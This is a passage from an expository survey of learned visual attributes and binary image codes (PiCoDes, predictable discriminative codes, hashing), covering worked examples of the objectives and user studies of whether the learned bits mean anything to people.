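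Some indirect evidence suggests that location matters. The recommender used only the position and size of the regions, yet it reduced the number of questions needed, so people's answers must have depended partly on where the spotlight fell. In the car study, workers rated from 1 to 10 whether a highlighted square was a meaningful part of the vehicle. They gave lower ratings to very small and very large squares, while the accuracy of a classifier using a single square kept falling as the square shrank. The size most useful to the classifier was therefore not the one workers found most meaningful. But changing the square also changed what the classifier measured, so the study did not test one dimension displayed in two ways.

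Maji describes a similar effect in a task without names. People judging which of two birds is more like a third can compare them in many ways. Wah and colleagues found that restricting the comparison to one part of the bird made interactive recognition more efficient. In a game by Deng, Krause and Fei-Fei (2013), players identify a blurred bird by uncovering small circles of the picture, which loses them points. Successful players can show which regions matter without having a word for them.

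Spotlighting a region does not guarantee that workers will agree on its name. For one region on a bird's head, workers wrote "eye", "forehead", "crown", "head" and "bill". In *Conditional Random Field Models for Structured Visual Object Recognition* (Duan, 2014), the names for one car attribute include both "back wheel" and "right headlight". Maji points out that some parts, such as the top right corner of a chair's left handle, have no ordinary name.

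The highlighted region may also leave out something the program uses. *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022) describes a unit in a neural network that responds to grass only if there are animals nearby. A person who sees only the highlighted grass would give the unit the wrong name. The bird detectors avoid this problem because they measure nothing outside the region. In many newer networks, the measurements of one part of the picture include information from other parts. The system in *Metonymy in vision models undermines attention-based interpretability* (2026) prevents this by processing each part separately.

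## Predictable binary codes

In Duan and colleagues' system, a candidate attribute entered the vocabulary only after a person had named it. Researchers working on image search learned the same kind of split without the naming step. To store and compare pictures with little memory and computation, they described each picture by a short string of bits, with each bit recording which side of one learned split the picture fell on. Nobody needed to know what a bit stood for as long as the string helped find the right pictures.

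### Why search needs short codes

The most accurate recognizers of the time needed too much storage per image for large collections. *PICODES* (Bergamo, Torresani and Fitzgibbon, 2011) gives the example of LP-β, which combines many nonlinear classifiers and needs more than 23 kilobytes to represent one image. A billion images would take up more than 23 terabytes at that rate, but only 16 gigabytes at 128 bits (16 bytes) each, which fits in the working memory of a single large computer.

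Codes are also quick to compare. The usual measure is the Hamming distance, the number of positions in which two codes differ. The codes 10110010 and 10010011 differ in the third and eighth positions, so their distance is 2, which a processor can compute in a few instructions. Rastegari, Choi and colleagues (2013) point out in *Predictable Dual-View Hashing* that 64 bits are enough to index about $10^{19}$ images. The difficulty is giving similar images similar codes.

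The simplest method, locality-sensitive hashing, can use random hyperplanes. A random hyperplane through the origin of the feature space separates two images at an angle $\theta$ from each other with probability $\theta/\pi$. Images 18 degrees apart therefore differ in about a tenth of their bits. The method preserves distances in the feature space but doesn't take categories into account.

Each of these bits has the form $1[w^\top x + b > 0]$, like the attributes in the earlier sections, so a 128-bit code can be read as a vocabulary of 128 attributes. If the code is short, categories have to share bits. If each of 128 bits detected only one of 256 categories, about half of the categories would have no bit. A random hyperplane also fits the formal definition, but there is little reason to expect people to recognize anything in it, whereas they might in a learned one.

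### Bits trained to recognize categories

Bergamo and colleagues designed their codes for a search in which a user supplies a few pictures of any kind of object and the program finds more pictures of that kind in a large collection. The program computes the codes before the user chooses a category, so the bits must be useful for categories that were not in the training set.

Classemes, an earlier method by Torresani, Szummer and Fitzgibbon, trained a classifier for each of many known categories and used the classifiers' outputs as bits. It then removed the least useful bits to shorten the code. Bergamo and colleagues objected that training each bit separately does not ensure that the bits work well together. They trained all the bits jointly for the final task and called the results PiCoDes, for "picture codes".

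Their program starts with 17,360 measurements of color, texture and shape. It expands them threefold, which lets a linear classifier approximate a nonlinear one, and then compresses the result to 6,415 numbers. These numbers, with a constant 1 added at the end, form the vector $x$. Bit $c$ is $1[a_c^\top x > 0]$. For $K$ training categories, $N$ images and $C$ bits, the program minimizes

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left\{\frac{1}{2}\|w_k\|^2 + \frac{\lambda}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell\left[y_{ik}\left(b_k + \sum_{c=1}^{C} w_{kc}\,1[a_c^\top x_i > 0]\right)\right]\right\}$$

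The expression in round brackets is the score of image $i$ for category $k$, a constant plus a weight for every bit that is 1. The label $y_{ik}$ is +1 if the image belongs to the category and −1 otherwise, and $\ell(t) = \max(0, 1-t)$ is the penalty an SVM uses. The formula is the ordinary objective for a set of linear SVMs, except that the optimization must find the features as well as the weights.

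The method alternates between two steps. It first keeps the bits fixed and trains a linear SVM for each category. It then keeps the category weights fixed and improves one bit at a time, calculating the total penalty for each image with the bit on and with it off.

Suppose there are two categories. With the bit off, an image has a penalty of 0.6 for its own category and 0.1 for the other, or 0.7 in total. With the bit on, the penalties are 0.1 and 0.4, or 0.5 in total. The bit should therefore be on for this image, and getting it wrong costs 0.2. Across all the images, the cost of a hyperplane $a_c$ is

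$$E(a_c) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} v_i\,1[z_i\,a_c^\top x_i > 0] + \text{const}$$

where $v_i$ is the cost of a wrong answer (0.2 in the example) and $z_i$ is −1 if the bit should be on and +1 if it should be off. This is a classification problem with weighted examples, whose labels come from the current category classifiers. Minimizing the number of weighted mistakes directly is too hard, so Bergamo and colleagues replaced each term with a hinge penalty that is never smaller than the original, which standard SVM software can minimize. They also tried replacing the hard threshold with a smooth curve during training and restoring the threshold afterwards. Those codes performed much worse.

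### Results on Caltech-256

Bergamo and colleagues trained the bits on 79,770 pictures from 2,659 ImageNet categories, leaving out every category whose name appeared in the test sets. In the main test, they trained a linear SVM on the codes of ten pictures from each category of Caltech-256, a collection with 256 kinds of object.

With 2,048 bits, the codes reached 30.5% accuracy, compared with 29.7% for LP-β on the same measurements. They took up about a hundredth of the space, and training and testing were about a hundred times faster. The small lead in accuracy may come from the extra ImageNet pictures used to train the codes but not LP-β.

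The PiCoDes also did much better than locality-sensitive hashing at every length from 128 to 2,048 bits. Long lists of random phrases had done almost as well as GPT-3's lists, but their scores were graded numbers rather than bits. A bit records only which side of a hyperplane an image is on, so the placement of the hyperplane matters much more.

The comparison with classemes is relevant to whether useful dimensions have names. Each classeme has a name of a kind, because every ImageNet category comes with a set of words that describe it, while a PiCoDe bit has none. At 512 bits, the PiCoDes reached 22.41% and the classemes 20.4%, even though the classemes had five times as many training images. This comparison is fairer than the one Farhadi and colleagues made in 2009, because both codes had the same length and used the same measurements.

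Even so, the two-point difference cannot be attributed to the missing names. The program had trained the PiCoDes jointly and the classemes separately, and joint training might also have improved a set of named bits. The classemes were also named after categories, such as a breed of dog, which are often narrower than attributes like "furry". The result does show that bits can be trained directly for the final task when they do not have to match a named target.

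In a second test, the program searched 150,000 pictures from 1,000 categories. The codes for the collection took up 36 megabytes. A search took about a second, including the time to train a classifier for the category. Precision at the top of the ranking exceeded 38%, compared with 0.1% for random choice.

### Pictures of six bits

Bergamo and colleagues say their bits detect "abstract categories", and they illustrate six of the 128 bits in their shortest code. For each of the six, they sorted the 150,000 test pictures by $a_c^\top x$ and printed the ten with the lowest values and the ten with the highest. They did not name the bits or ask anyone else to do so.

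The sign of a bit is arbitrary, because swapping 0 and 1 does not affect the category classifier. Bergamo and colleagues therefore warn that the visual pattern a bit detects may appear at either end of its row. The pictures at the other end may have little in common except that they lack the pattern.

Twenty pictures out of 150,000 are weak evidence of what a bit represents, and these twenty are the most extreme. Parikh and Grauman's collages covered almost the whole range. A person shown only the extremes might see ten round objects on white backgrounds and call the bit "round". But the category classifier receives the same 1 for every picture on that side of the hyperplane, including thousands close to it, and many of those may be neither round nor on white. The name could therefore describe the bit badly even if it fits the ten pictures. The six examples also don't show how the other 122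 bits would look.

### Codes that a classifier can predict

The PiCoDe objective contains the term $\|w_k\|^2$, which favors a wide margin between categories once the images have codes. It has no such term for the hyperplanes that produce the codes, so one of them may pass through a region dense with images, where small differences between images decide the value of the bit.

*Attribute discovery via predictable discriminative binary codes* (Rastegari, Farhadi and Forsyth, 2012) seeks codes that separate the categories and that a classifier can learn to predict from the image. These aims can conflict. Giving each of 256 categories a random 128-bit code would separate them very well, since two categories would differ in about 64 bits on average. But the first bit might put kayaks, spiders and teapots on one side and horses, ladders and mushrooms on the other. A linear classifier may find no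 hyperplane that does this, and would then get the bit wrong for many new pictures. Codes based only on visual similarity are easy to predict, but may be the same for two categories that look alike.

In the 2013 paper, Rastegari and colleagues call a bit predictable if its value for an image can be predicted from its values for the image's nearest neighbors. Suppose a hundred street scenes have green shares between 0.28 and 0.32. A bit with its threshold at 0.30 gives about half of them a 1 and the rest a 0, and a second photograph of the same street on a cloudier day might get a different value. If the next group of images starts at 0.60, a threshold of 0.45 gives all the street scenes the same value, and each is at least 0.13 from the threshold. For the same reason, a hyperplane with a wide margin on both sides produces a predictable bit.

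They contrast this with canonical correlation analysis, a standard way to find matching directions in two kinds of data. That method forces the hyperplanes to be at right angles to one another, and in their illustration some of them cut through tight clusters. The wide-margin hyperplanes can be at any angle and run through the gaps between clusters.

### Three aims in one objective

The 2012 method needs images with category labels. Unlike an attribute table that assigns its values to whole categories, it gives each image a code of its own. The images of a category should have similar codes, images of different categories should have different ones, and a wide-margin classifier should be able to predict each bit. A simplified objective with these three aims is

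$$\min\ \gamma\left(\sum_{\text{same}} d(b_i,b_j) - \sum_{\text{different}} d(b_i,b_j)\right) + \sum_{s=1}^{k}\left(\lambda\|w_s\|^2 + \sum_i \xi_{is}\right)$$

subject to

$$(2b_{is}-1)(w_s^\top x_i + \beta_s) \ge 1 - \xi_{is}, \qquad \xi_{is} \ge 0$$

Here $b_i$ is the code of image $i$, $b_{is}$ is its $s$-th bit, and $d$ is the Hamming distance. The first sum runs over pairs of images from the same category, and the second over pairs from different categories. The rest is $k$ ordinary SVMs, one per bit. The $s$-th SVM has weights $w_s$ and a constant $\beta_s$, and its labels are the current values of bit $s$ (the factor $2b_{is}-1$ turns 1 and 0 into +1 and −1). As before, $\xi_{is}$ is how far image $i$ falls short of the margin on its own side.

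The number $\gamma$ sets how much the categories matter. If it is very large, all images of a category get the same code, whatever they look like. If it is zero, the program looks for wide gaps and ignores the labels, like the max-margin clustering in the 2011 system. Rastegari, Farhadi and Forsyth wanted something in between, because they regard category membership as a good but imperfect guide to visual similarity. Their codes therefore separate the categories "unless there is strong visual evidence against it".

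The program cannot easily find the codes and the hyperplanes at the same time, because each depends on the other, so it alternates between them. It trains an SVM for each bit on the current codes, then revises the codes using the SVMs' outputs and the distances within and between categories. It repeats these two steps until little changes. Like the other alternating methods, it may miss the best solution.

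With only these three aims, all $k$ bits could learn the same good split, which would make all but one redundant. The 2013 method discourages this by adding the term $\|BB^\top - I\|^2$, where each row of $B$ contains one bit's values for all the images. The off-diagonal entries of $BB^\top$ are large in magnitude when two bits tend to agree or disagree across the images, so the term favors unrelated bits.

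### A street with trees

An invented example with three forest images, three street images and two bits shows when an image's code differs from its category's. To keep the arithmetic short, the first bit depends only on the share of green pixels and the second only on the share of pixels on vertical edges. All the forest images start with the code 1,0 and all the street images with 0,1.

| Picture | Green | Vertical edges | First code | Revised code |
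|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forest 1 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 1,0 | 1,0 |
| Forest 2 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 1,0 | 1,0 |
| Forest 3 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 1,0 | 1,0 |
| Street 1 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0,1 | 0,1 |
| Street 2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0,1 | 0,1 |
| Street 3, lined with trees | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0,1 | 1,1 |

The second bit is easy to predict. Its SVM puts the threshold at 0.5, halfway across the gap between 0.3 and 0.7, and every image is on the correct side of the margin. The first bit is harder because Street 3 is as green as Forest 2 but has the opposite label. With $\lambda = 0.01$, the best SVM for the green share $x_1$ has the output

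$$4x_1 - 1.8$$

This is +1 for Street 3, which should be at −1 or below, so $\xi$ is 2. It is 0.6 for Forest 1, which should be at +1 or above, so $\xi$ is 0.4. These two $\xi$ values and the weight term, $0.01 \times 4^2 = 0.16$, add up to an objective value of 2.56 for this bit.

If the program changes the first bit of Street 3 from 0 to 1, the retrained SVM outputs $5x_1 - 2$ and every image is on the correct side of the margin. The SVM's objective falls by 2.31, to $0.01 \times 5^2 = 0.25$.

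It also makes the codes worse at grouping the images by category. Street 3 now differs from each of the other two streets by one bit, which adds 2 to the distances within categories. It differs from each of the three forests by one bit instead of two, which reduces the distances between categories by 3. With $\gamma = 0.2$, the penalty is $0.2 \times 5 = 1$. Since 1 is less than 2.31, the program makes the change. With $\gamma = 0.5$, the penalty would be 2.5, so Street 3 would keep the code of the other streets.

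Keeping the old label would not have helped recognize tree-lined streets. A new picture has no category label, so its bits come from the hyperplanes alone. Both versions of the first SVM output 1 for a street with a green share of 0.7. The wrong label only pulled the hyperplane closer to Forest 1. The two categories are still easy to tell apart after the change because the second bit is 1 for all streets and 0 for all forests.

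The change also makes the first bit easier to describe. At first, its labels meant "forest rather than street", a distinction that the green share could not fully express. Afterwards they match "green", a property of forests and some streets. In the 2011 system, purification would instead have grouped the tree-lined street with the other streets.

However, the visual evidence that outweighs a category label isn't necessarily something people care about. If most of the cows in a collection stand on grass and a few on a beach, a bit in the code may change for the beach pictures because of the sand. That bit would be predictable, and might even be useful if other animals in the collection also appear on beaches, but it would reveal little about cows.

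### Accuracy with 128 bits

Rastegari and colleagues report that linear SVMs using their codes matched the 2012 state of the art on Caltech-256 with only 128 bits and surpassed it with longer codes. On ImageNet, a much larger collection, the codes outperformed the best earlier methods for learning binary codes.

The year before, Bergamo and colleagues had needed 2,048 bits, sixteen times as many, to match LP-β. The two results are hard to compare on length alone, because performance also depends on the categories used to learn the bits. Bergamo and colleagues kept every Caltech-256 category out of training, which makes the task harder than training and testing on the same categories.

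Wide margins plausibly explain good accuracy with few bits. Each wrong bit is a larger part of a short code, so it matters more that new pictures get the intended values. Bits chosen only to separate the training categories may do so perfectly and then fail on new pictures. Accuracy alone cannot confirm this explanation, because the 2012 codes and the PiCoDes differ in more than their margins.

### In what sense the bits are attributes

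The 2012 abstract ends with the claim that the codes "can discover a discriminative set of attributes". The results on Caltech-256 are evidence that the codes are discriminative, and their bits are attributes in the formal sense. But neither the objective nor the accuracy figures involve people, so they don't show whether a person looking at the images on the two sides of a bit would see a consistent concept. A later user study tested this for these codes, among others.

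Two of the three researchers, Rastegari and Farhadi, soon described the result more cautiously. In *Adding Unlabeled Samples to Categories by Learned Attributes* (Choi et al., 2013), they and their colleagues call the bits "implicit attributes" that are "not necessarily semantic".

One experiment used the bits to enlarge small training sets. It started with ten labeled pictures of each of eleven categories, such as lemons and greyhounds, and a pool of thousands of unlabeled pictures. A program described every picture with 400 bits learned from 93 similar categories, then added to each category the unlabeled pictures whose bits matched it best. Average precision over the eleven categories rose from 30.26% to 37.90%, whereas adding nearest neighbors instead lowered it to 21.34%. The bits thus captured similarities that helped with categories outside their own training set, although precision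 for greyhounds fell from 15.24% to 14.75%.

For dalmatians, Choi and colleagues note that the added pictures share characteristics such as being dotted and having four legs. This is the closest they come to naming the bits, but it describes pictures selected using a weighted sum of all 400 bits. There may be a single bit for "dotted", or the spots may show up only in a combination of many bits, none of which would suggest spots on its own.

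Predictable bits may be meaningful more often than others, since a wide margin could help people as well as classifiers tell the two sides apart. If the hyperplane ran through a dense cluster of images, those on either side would look much the same. But a wide margin may also come from a combination of measurements that no one would notice, such as a slight difference in color together with a slight difference in texture. The margin also depends on how the program scales its measurements, and people don't perceive differences on the same scale.

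### The same bits from sentences

The 2013 method uses words again, but as data rather than as names for attributes. It learns two sets of hyperplanes, one for pictures and one for text about them, with the aim of making both produce the same code. One of its datasets has 1,000 photographs from the PASCAL collection, each with five sentences by Mechanical Turk workers. The other has 14,340 photographs of scenes, with workers' judgments on 102 attributes, such as "vegetation" and "open area", instead of sentences.

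The program trains the two sets of hyperplanes alternately. It computes the bits from the text and uses them as labels to train SVMs on the pictures, then computes the bits from the pictures and uses those to train SVMs on the text. With 32-bit codes, the text and picture codes differed by fewer than three bits on average after 15 rounds. For lengths from 16 to 256 bits, they differed in about a tenth of the positions.

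If a program can predict a bit from what people wrote about a picture, the bit must correspond to something that people put into words. The category-based codes don't guarantee this. Predictability still doesn't give the bit a name, because the text side of a bit is also a hyperplane. For the PASCAL sentences, the program measures how similar the words in a sentence are to each of 1,200 dictionary words, and a bit is a weighted sum of these similarities. That sum could correspond to "outdoors", or to a mixture of boats, dogs and sofas that nobody would describe in a single phrase. The agreement figures also describe progress during training, so they may overstate agreement on new pictures and sentences.

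Rastegari's doctoral thesis, *Rich and Efficient Visual Data Representation* (2016), presents both kinds of code as part of one program. He argues that a representation for understanding images should be rich in semantic information as well as efficient. He uses "semantic supervision" to mean category labels and textual descriptions. Farhadi and colleagues (2009) used "semantic" more narrowly, for attributes that have names. In Rastegari's looser sense, a code can be semantic if it puts two pictures of cats close together, even if none of its bits has a name.

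### Codes from deep networks

Later methods pursued the same aims with different techniques. *Learning Predictable and Discriminative Attributes for Visual Recognition* also requires attributes that a program can reliably predict from the image. To handle categories whose members look very different, it uses information about which images within a category lie close to one another. Its tests used Caltech-256 and Animals with Attributes.

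Yang, Lin and Chen (2015), in *Supervised Learning of Semantics-Preserving Hash via Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, moved the bits into a layer of a deep network. They assume that a few hidden attributes, each either on or off, determine an image's category. The network learns the bits together with its other features by reducing the classification error and meeting other criteria for a good code. The classification error does not depend on whether the bits have obvious names.

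By 2021, researchers could learn codes of about 20 bits for the thousand categories in the standard ImageNet test, with a code for each category as well as for each image. At this length, the need to be brief may itself work against names. If a share $p$ of the categories has a 1 in some position, that bit provides at most

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits of information about the category. This is 1 if half the categories have a 1, and about 0.29 if only 5% do. Telling a thousand equally common categories apart takes almost 10 bits of information, so in a 20-bit code each bit has to provide about half a bit on average. To do so, it must separate at least about 110 categories from the rest. "Alive" would qualify, but "has horns" would not, and there may not be twenty unrelated properties that are so broad and also have a name.

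Each bit of the 128-bit codes for Caltech-256 needed to carry much less information. Distinguishing 256 categories takes 8 bits of information, or about 0.06 for each bit of the code, and a property shared by only two categories provides that much. In practice the bits need to provide more, because some will be wrong for any given picture. A code of that length still has room for narrow properties, which are often the ones with familiar names, but the training objective doesn't reward the program for choosing them.

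## How many learned bits mean something to people

The accuracy of a binary code does not show whether its bits mean anything to people. Liu, Wiliem and colleagues (2016), in *Automatic and Quantitative Evaluation of Attribute Discovery Methods*, asked people about the bits of five kinds of binary code:

- random hyperplanes (locality-sensitive hashing)
- iterative quantization, which looks for bits that lose as little as possible when they replace the original measurements
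- spectral hashing, which tries to give neighboring images similar codes
- the predictable codes of Rastegari and colleagues
- PiCoDes

Only the last two use category labels. A journal version, *What is the Best Way for Extracting Meaningful Attributes from Pictures?*, adds supervised hashing, which also uses them.

At two minutes per bit, one worker needs 320 minutes to judge 32 bits from each of five codes, and every new method requires another round of judging. Liu and colleagues therefore also developed a faster score, which takes about 35 seconds per dataset, and checked it against the human answers.

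### Distance from human labels

The score relies on Parikh and Grauman's assumption that meaningful attributes resemble one another. Liu and colleagues represent a split as a vector $z$ of $N$ entries, each +1 or −1, that records which side of the split each image in a fixed set of $N$ falls on. Using this vector instead of the hyperplane's coordinates lets them compare bits that come from entirely different measurements.

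The attributes that people have marked in the same images are vectors of the same kind, and form the columns of a matrix $A$. The distance of a learned bit from them is the error that remains after rebuilding it from the human labels:

$$\min_{r}\ \|Ar - z\|^2$$

Here $r$ holds the weight of each label. Liu and colleagues use two restricted versions. In the convex-hull version, the weights cannot be negative and must add up to 1, so the program looks for the weighted average of labels that comes closest to the bit. The one-to-one version pairs each bit with a single label and uses no label twice, repeatedly picking the bit and label that agree on the most images.

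Suppose people label images of a forest, a meadow, a street and a tall building, in that order, as (1,1,0,0) for "natural" and (1,0,1,1) for "tall", with 0 in place of −1 to simplify the arithmetic. A learned bit has the values (1,1,1,0) for the same images. It differs from "natural" on one image and from "tall" on two, so its one-to-one distance is 1. The best weighted average is two thirds "natural" and one third "tall", or (1, 0.67, 0.33, 0.33), which leaves an error of 0.67.

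When bits and labels are zeros and ones, the one-to-one distance is the number of images on which a bit and its label disagree. The distances in the journal version fit this reading. For sets of 16 bits on 1,434 photographs of scenes, the average distance was 675 for random attributes (47% of the images, about what coin tosses would give), 491 for Rastegari's codes (34%) and 288 for PiCoDes (20%). Human labels that the researchers had set aside had a distance of 182 (13%) from the remaining labels.

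### From distance to score

To make such distances easier to interpret, Liu and colleagues divide the human labels into two sets. The first, $S^1$, serves as the reference. The second, $S^2$, stands in for a discovered vocabulary that is certainly meaningful. The program adds random attributes to $S^2$ until the mixture is, on average, as far from $S^1$ as the code under test. If this takes $g$ random attributes, the score is

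$$\gamma = 100\left(1 - \frac{g}{|S^2| + g}\right)$$

The program computes the percentage of human-labeled attributes in the mixture for both distances, and the final score is the average of the two percentages.

Rastegari's codes scored 19.8 on the object dataset in the 2016 conference paper. If $S^2$ contains 32 attributes, then $32/(32+g) = 0.198$, and $g$ is about 130. In that case, the codes were as far from the reference labels as 32 human-labeled attributes mixed with 130 random ones. The calibration uses an average, so a code gets the same score whether a few of its bits are very close to the labels or all of them are moderately far away. The score therefore doesn't mean that a fifth of the bits were meaningful.

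The convex-hull version has a simpler form. Each attribute contributes its own distance to the average, so adding random attributes moves the average in proportion from the human distance $d_h$ toward the random distance $d_r$. For a code at distance $d$, the score is therefore about

$$100 \cdot \frac{d_r - d}{d_r - d_h}$$

The score depends on $d_h$, which depends on how the researchers divide the labels. With a random division of the object labels, a set of 16 PiCoDe bits was closer to the reference (12.52) than the human labels in $S^2$ were (18.29). No number of random attributes could match that distance, and the formula would give a score above 100.

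The journal version avoids such cases by always including in the reference set the 22 object labels that are hardest to rebuild from the others. The distance of the remaining human labels fell to 12.09, while the distances of the codes hardly changed. With this selection, the published scores fell from 19.8 to 8.4 for Rastegari's codes and from 81.2 to 63.3 for PiCoDes, although the human judgments of these codes were the same in both papers.

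### The user study

The participants were university staff and students from fields including engineering, history and philosophy. For each bit, they saw a set of positive and a set of negative images, and said whether the two sets showed a consistent visual concept. Each response covered eight randomly chosen bits, and the researchers collected over 100 responses for each code length.

They used Farhadi and colleagues' PASCAL and Yahoo images for objects, and the scene photographs with 102 attributes that Rastegari and colleagues had used in 2013. They did not ask people about Animals with Attributes, which they thought required zoological knowledge, or about a fourth dataset, which consisted of videos. The table shows the percentage of "yes" answers for 32-bit codes, next to the scores from the journal version.

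| Code | Category labels? | Objects: people | Objects: score | Scenes: people | Scenes: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random hyperplanes | No | 0 | 1.7 | 0 | 3.4 |
| Iterative quantization | No | 20 | 4.5 | 22 | 16.4 |
| Spectral hashing | No | 34 | 11.7 | 25 | 23.8 |
| Rastegari's codes | Yes | 32 | 8.4 | 30 | 24.6 |
| Supervised hashing | Yes | 60 | 38.9 | 25 | 23.0 |
| PiCoDes | Yes | 71 | 63.3 | 43 | 71.5 |

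The random hyperplanes act as a control, which the 2011 experiments lacked. They scored zero, so participants evidently did not say "yes" to every collection of pictures, and the other percentages probably reflect something participants saw. Exactly zero is still surprising, since a random hyperplane should occasionally correspond to something visible, such as brightness.

Small differences in the table mean little because each percentage describes only 32 bits, no matter how many people took part. If about a third of the bits a method produces are meaningful, the share in a set of 32 will typically vary by about eight points from one set to another. The 34% for spectral hashing and the 32% for Rastegari's codes are therefore indistinguishable. PiCoDes' lead over Rastegari's codes is convincing for objects (39 points) but much less so for scenes (13 points).

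### Are useful bits less meaningful?

Most bits in most of these codes meant nothing to the participants. Rastegari's codes had been accurate with few bits, yet people saw a consistent concept in only about 30% of the bits learned here. A classifier can evidently make good use of many splits that make no sense to people. Wide margins did not make most bits meaningful either.

But the codes trained to separate categories had a larger share of meaningful bits than random hyperplanes on both datasets, which suggests that usefulness and meaning aren't opposites. PiCoDes, which are much more accurate than random hyperplanes, had the largest share.

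Category labels were not necessary for this, since spectral hashing does not use them and did about as well as Rastegari's codes. Liu and colleagues conclude that a discovery method should both separate the categories and preserve the similarity between neighboring images. A later paper from the group, *Multi-modal joint clustering with application for unsupervised attribute discovery*, clusters images without category labels.

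PiCoDes did much better than Rastegari's codes on objects, although both methods look for discriminative bits. Liu and colleagues suggest that this is because PiCoDes learn each bit individually, whereas Rastegari's method learns whole codes and may sacrifice the meaning of single bits to separate the categories. Their explanation is only partly right, because all the bits of a PiCoDe serve a joint objective.

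The preparation of the images may also have favored PiCoDes. Liu and colleagues expanded and compressed the measurements for every code using a method Bergamo and colleagues had designed for PiCoDes, which do much worse without it. Liu and colleagues observed that the method also helped the other codes, but published no figures.

Another possibility is that some of the meaningful bits were category detectors. The object codes came from only 20 training categories, so a 32-bit code could include one bit that picks out buses and another that picks out sheep. People would see a consistent concept in each, even though neither is an attribute shared by several categories. The scene codes came from 144 categories, too many for each to have its own bit. That would explain why the share of meaningful bits fell from 71% for objects to 43% for scenes with PiCoDes, and from 60% to 25% with supervised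 hashing, while it changed little with Rastegari's codes. The difficulty of the scene photographs could also have contributed to the drop.

The study compared whole codes and did not measure how accurately these 32-bit codes classify images. Testing whether the meaningful bits in a code are also the useful ones would require removing each bit in turn, recording how much accuracy falls, and comparing the losses for meaningful and meaningless bits. Comparing whole codes is not enough, because a code can have a high share of both useful and meaningful bits even if its most useful bits are the hardest to understand.

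### What the score rewards

The score follows the human answers closely. Liu and colleagues fitted a logarithmic curve to the six codes on each dataset, and it accounted for 99% of the variation in the human shares for objects and 98% for scenes. They also adapted Parikh and Grauman's nameability model, training it once on the human labels instead of updating it after each answer. Its results accounted for 64% of the variation for objects and 89% for scenes. It ranked iterative quantization above spectral hashing on both datasets, whereas people ranked them the other way round.

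Each curve has two adjustable numbers but is fitted to only six points. For scenes, four of the six codes have scores between 16 and 25, with 22% to 30% of their bits meaningful to people, so the fit depends mostly on the other two, random hyperplanes at one end and PiCoDes at the other. The curves also differ between datasets. A score of 24 corresponds to about half of the bits being meaningful for objects but just over a quarter for scenes, so on a new dataset the score can replace the user study only if some human answers are available to calibrate it.

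A more basic problem is that the score measures how close a bit is to existing labels. In the four-image example, the learned bit puts the forest, the meadow and the street on one side and the tall building on the other. If the street has trees, people might easily name the bit "leafy", but its distance is still above zero because "leafy" isn't on the list of labels.

The researchers tried to rebuild each object label from all the others. This worked well for "vegetation", which the program could rebuild from "leaf" and "pot", and for labels that often occur together, such as "sail" and "mast". It worked badly for "metal", "3D boxy" and "occluded". If "metal" had been missing from the list, a bit that detected metal perfectly would have counted as far from meaningful. The score therefore penalizes bits that detect nameable properties nobody had thought to label.

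The score also penalizes a bit whose positive and negative sides are swapped, even though which side counts as positive is often arbitrary. A bit that is on for everything that isn't furry disagrees with "furry" on every image, although a person could name it at once. Liu and colleagues motivate the score with the example that red is neither green nor blue, but a weighted average with no negative weights cannot express "neither".

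Bits that are rarely on have the opposite advantage. If only 2% of the photographs show a sail, a bit that is off for every photograph agrees with "sail" on 98% of them. The one-to-one distance would make this useless bit look more meaningful than a typical human label. Rare labels can also help bits that come on for a few unrelated images, at least until the program has used up those labels. This may partly explain why PiCoDes' average distance on the object dataset rose from 359 to 1,872 when the code grew from 16 to 32 bits.

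The results without human answers need particular caution. Iterative quantization scored 41.6 on Animals with Attributes, compared with 4.5 on objects, and spectral hashing scored 80.7. Because that dataset labels species rather than individual pictures, a bit can come close to the labels by giving all pictures of a species the same value. It is unknown whether people would see a concept in such a bit.

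### From a consistent concept to a name

Participants in the user study said whether they saw a concept but did not have to name it. Liu, Wiliem and colleagues (2016) asked experts for names in a related experiment, described in *Determining the best attributes for surveillance video keywords generation*. The experiment used 108 low-resolution videos, filmed from a tower, of people performing nine actions, such as digging, waving and jumping. The program learned 16 bits for each of three codes.

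| Code | Bits that experts could name, of 16 | Keywords that experts judged correct |
|---|---|---|
| PiCoDes | 9 | 77.7% |
| Spectral hashing | 8 | 55.9% |
| Random hyperplanes | 3 | 48.3% |

The second column comes from using the names as keywords. If a named bit was on for a video, the program attached the bit's name to the video, and experts judged whether the name fit.

The codes rank in the same order as in the user study, but experts named three random bits, while participants in the user study saw no concept in any random bit. The videos may partly explain this difference, since they show only nine actions in two places, and a bit that separates any few actions from the rest has a good chance of fitting a short description.

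Nine of the 17 names for PiCoDe and spectral-hashing bits contain the word "not", such as "person not jumping" and "person not carrying". Such names can be correct but uninformative. Jumping is one of nine equally frequent actions, so "person not jumping" would be correct for 89% of the videos it was attached to even if the program chose them at random. Two other PiCoDe bits were named "concrete square" and "lawn scenes". Every video shows one of these two places, so the names describe opposite sides of the same split.

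A list of nine names can therefore contain fewer than nine useful attributes. The user study's count could be wrong in the other direction, because people can recognize a concept they have no word for. The two experiments used different images and people, so their results cannot show how often a bit that people find consistent also has a name. Measuring this would require asking the same people both questions about the same bits.

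## People asked to describe the features of deep networks

In *Quantifying Learnability and Describability of Visual Concepts Emerging in Representation Learning*, Laina, Fong and Vedaldi (2020) came close to asking both questions about the same images. They studied groups of pictures that deep networks had formed without category labels. They tested whether people could pick out new members of a group after seeing examples of it (its learnability) and after reading only a description of it (its describability). Both tests have right and wrong answers, so the results don't depend on participants' opinions of whether they saw a concept.

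### Two tests of the same cluster

The groups came from two networks trained on ImageNet pictures without labels. SeLa learns image measurements and divides the pictures into 3,000 clusters at the same time. MoCo learns only the measurements, so Laina and colleagues grouped these into another 3,000 clusters with k-means, a standard clustering method.

In the learnability test, a Mechanical Turk worker saw ten random pictures from a cluster, then chose which of two more pictures fitted them better. One of the two came from the cluster and the other was a random picture from outside it. The describability test used the same pairs but replaced the ten pictures with a short description written by a person. Guessing would be right 50% of the time in either test.

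Laina and colleagues sampled clusters according to how closely they matched ImageNet's 1,000 categories. They measured the match by purity,

$$\Pi = 1 - \frac{H}{\log 1000}$$

where $H$ is the entropy of the ImageNet labels in the cluster. If all the pictures have the same label, $H$ is zero and the purity is 1. If they are spread evenly over $n$ labels, $H$ is $\log n$, which gives a purity of 0.67 for ten labels and 0.33 for a hundred.

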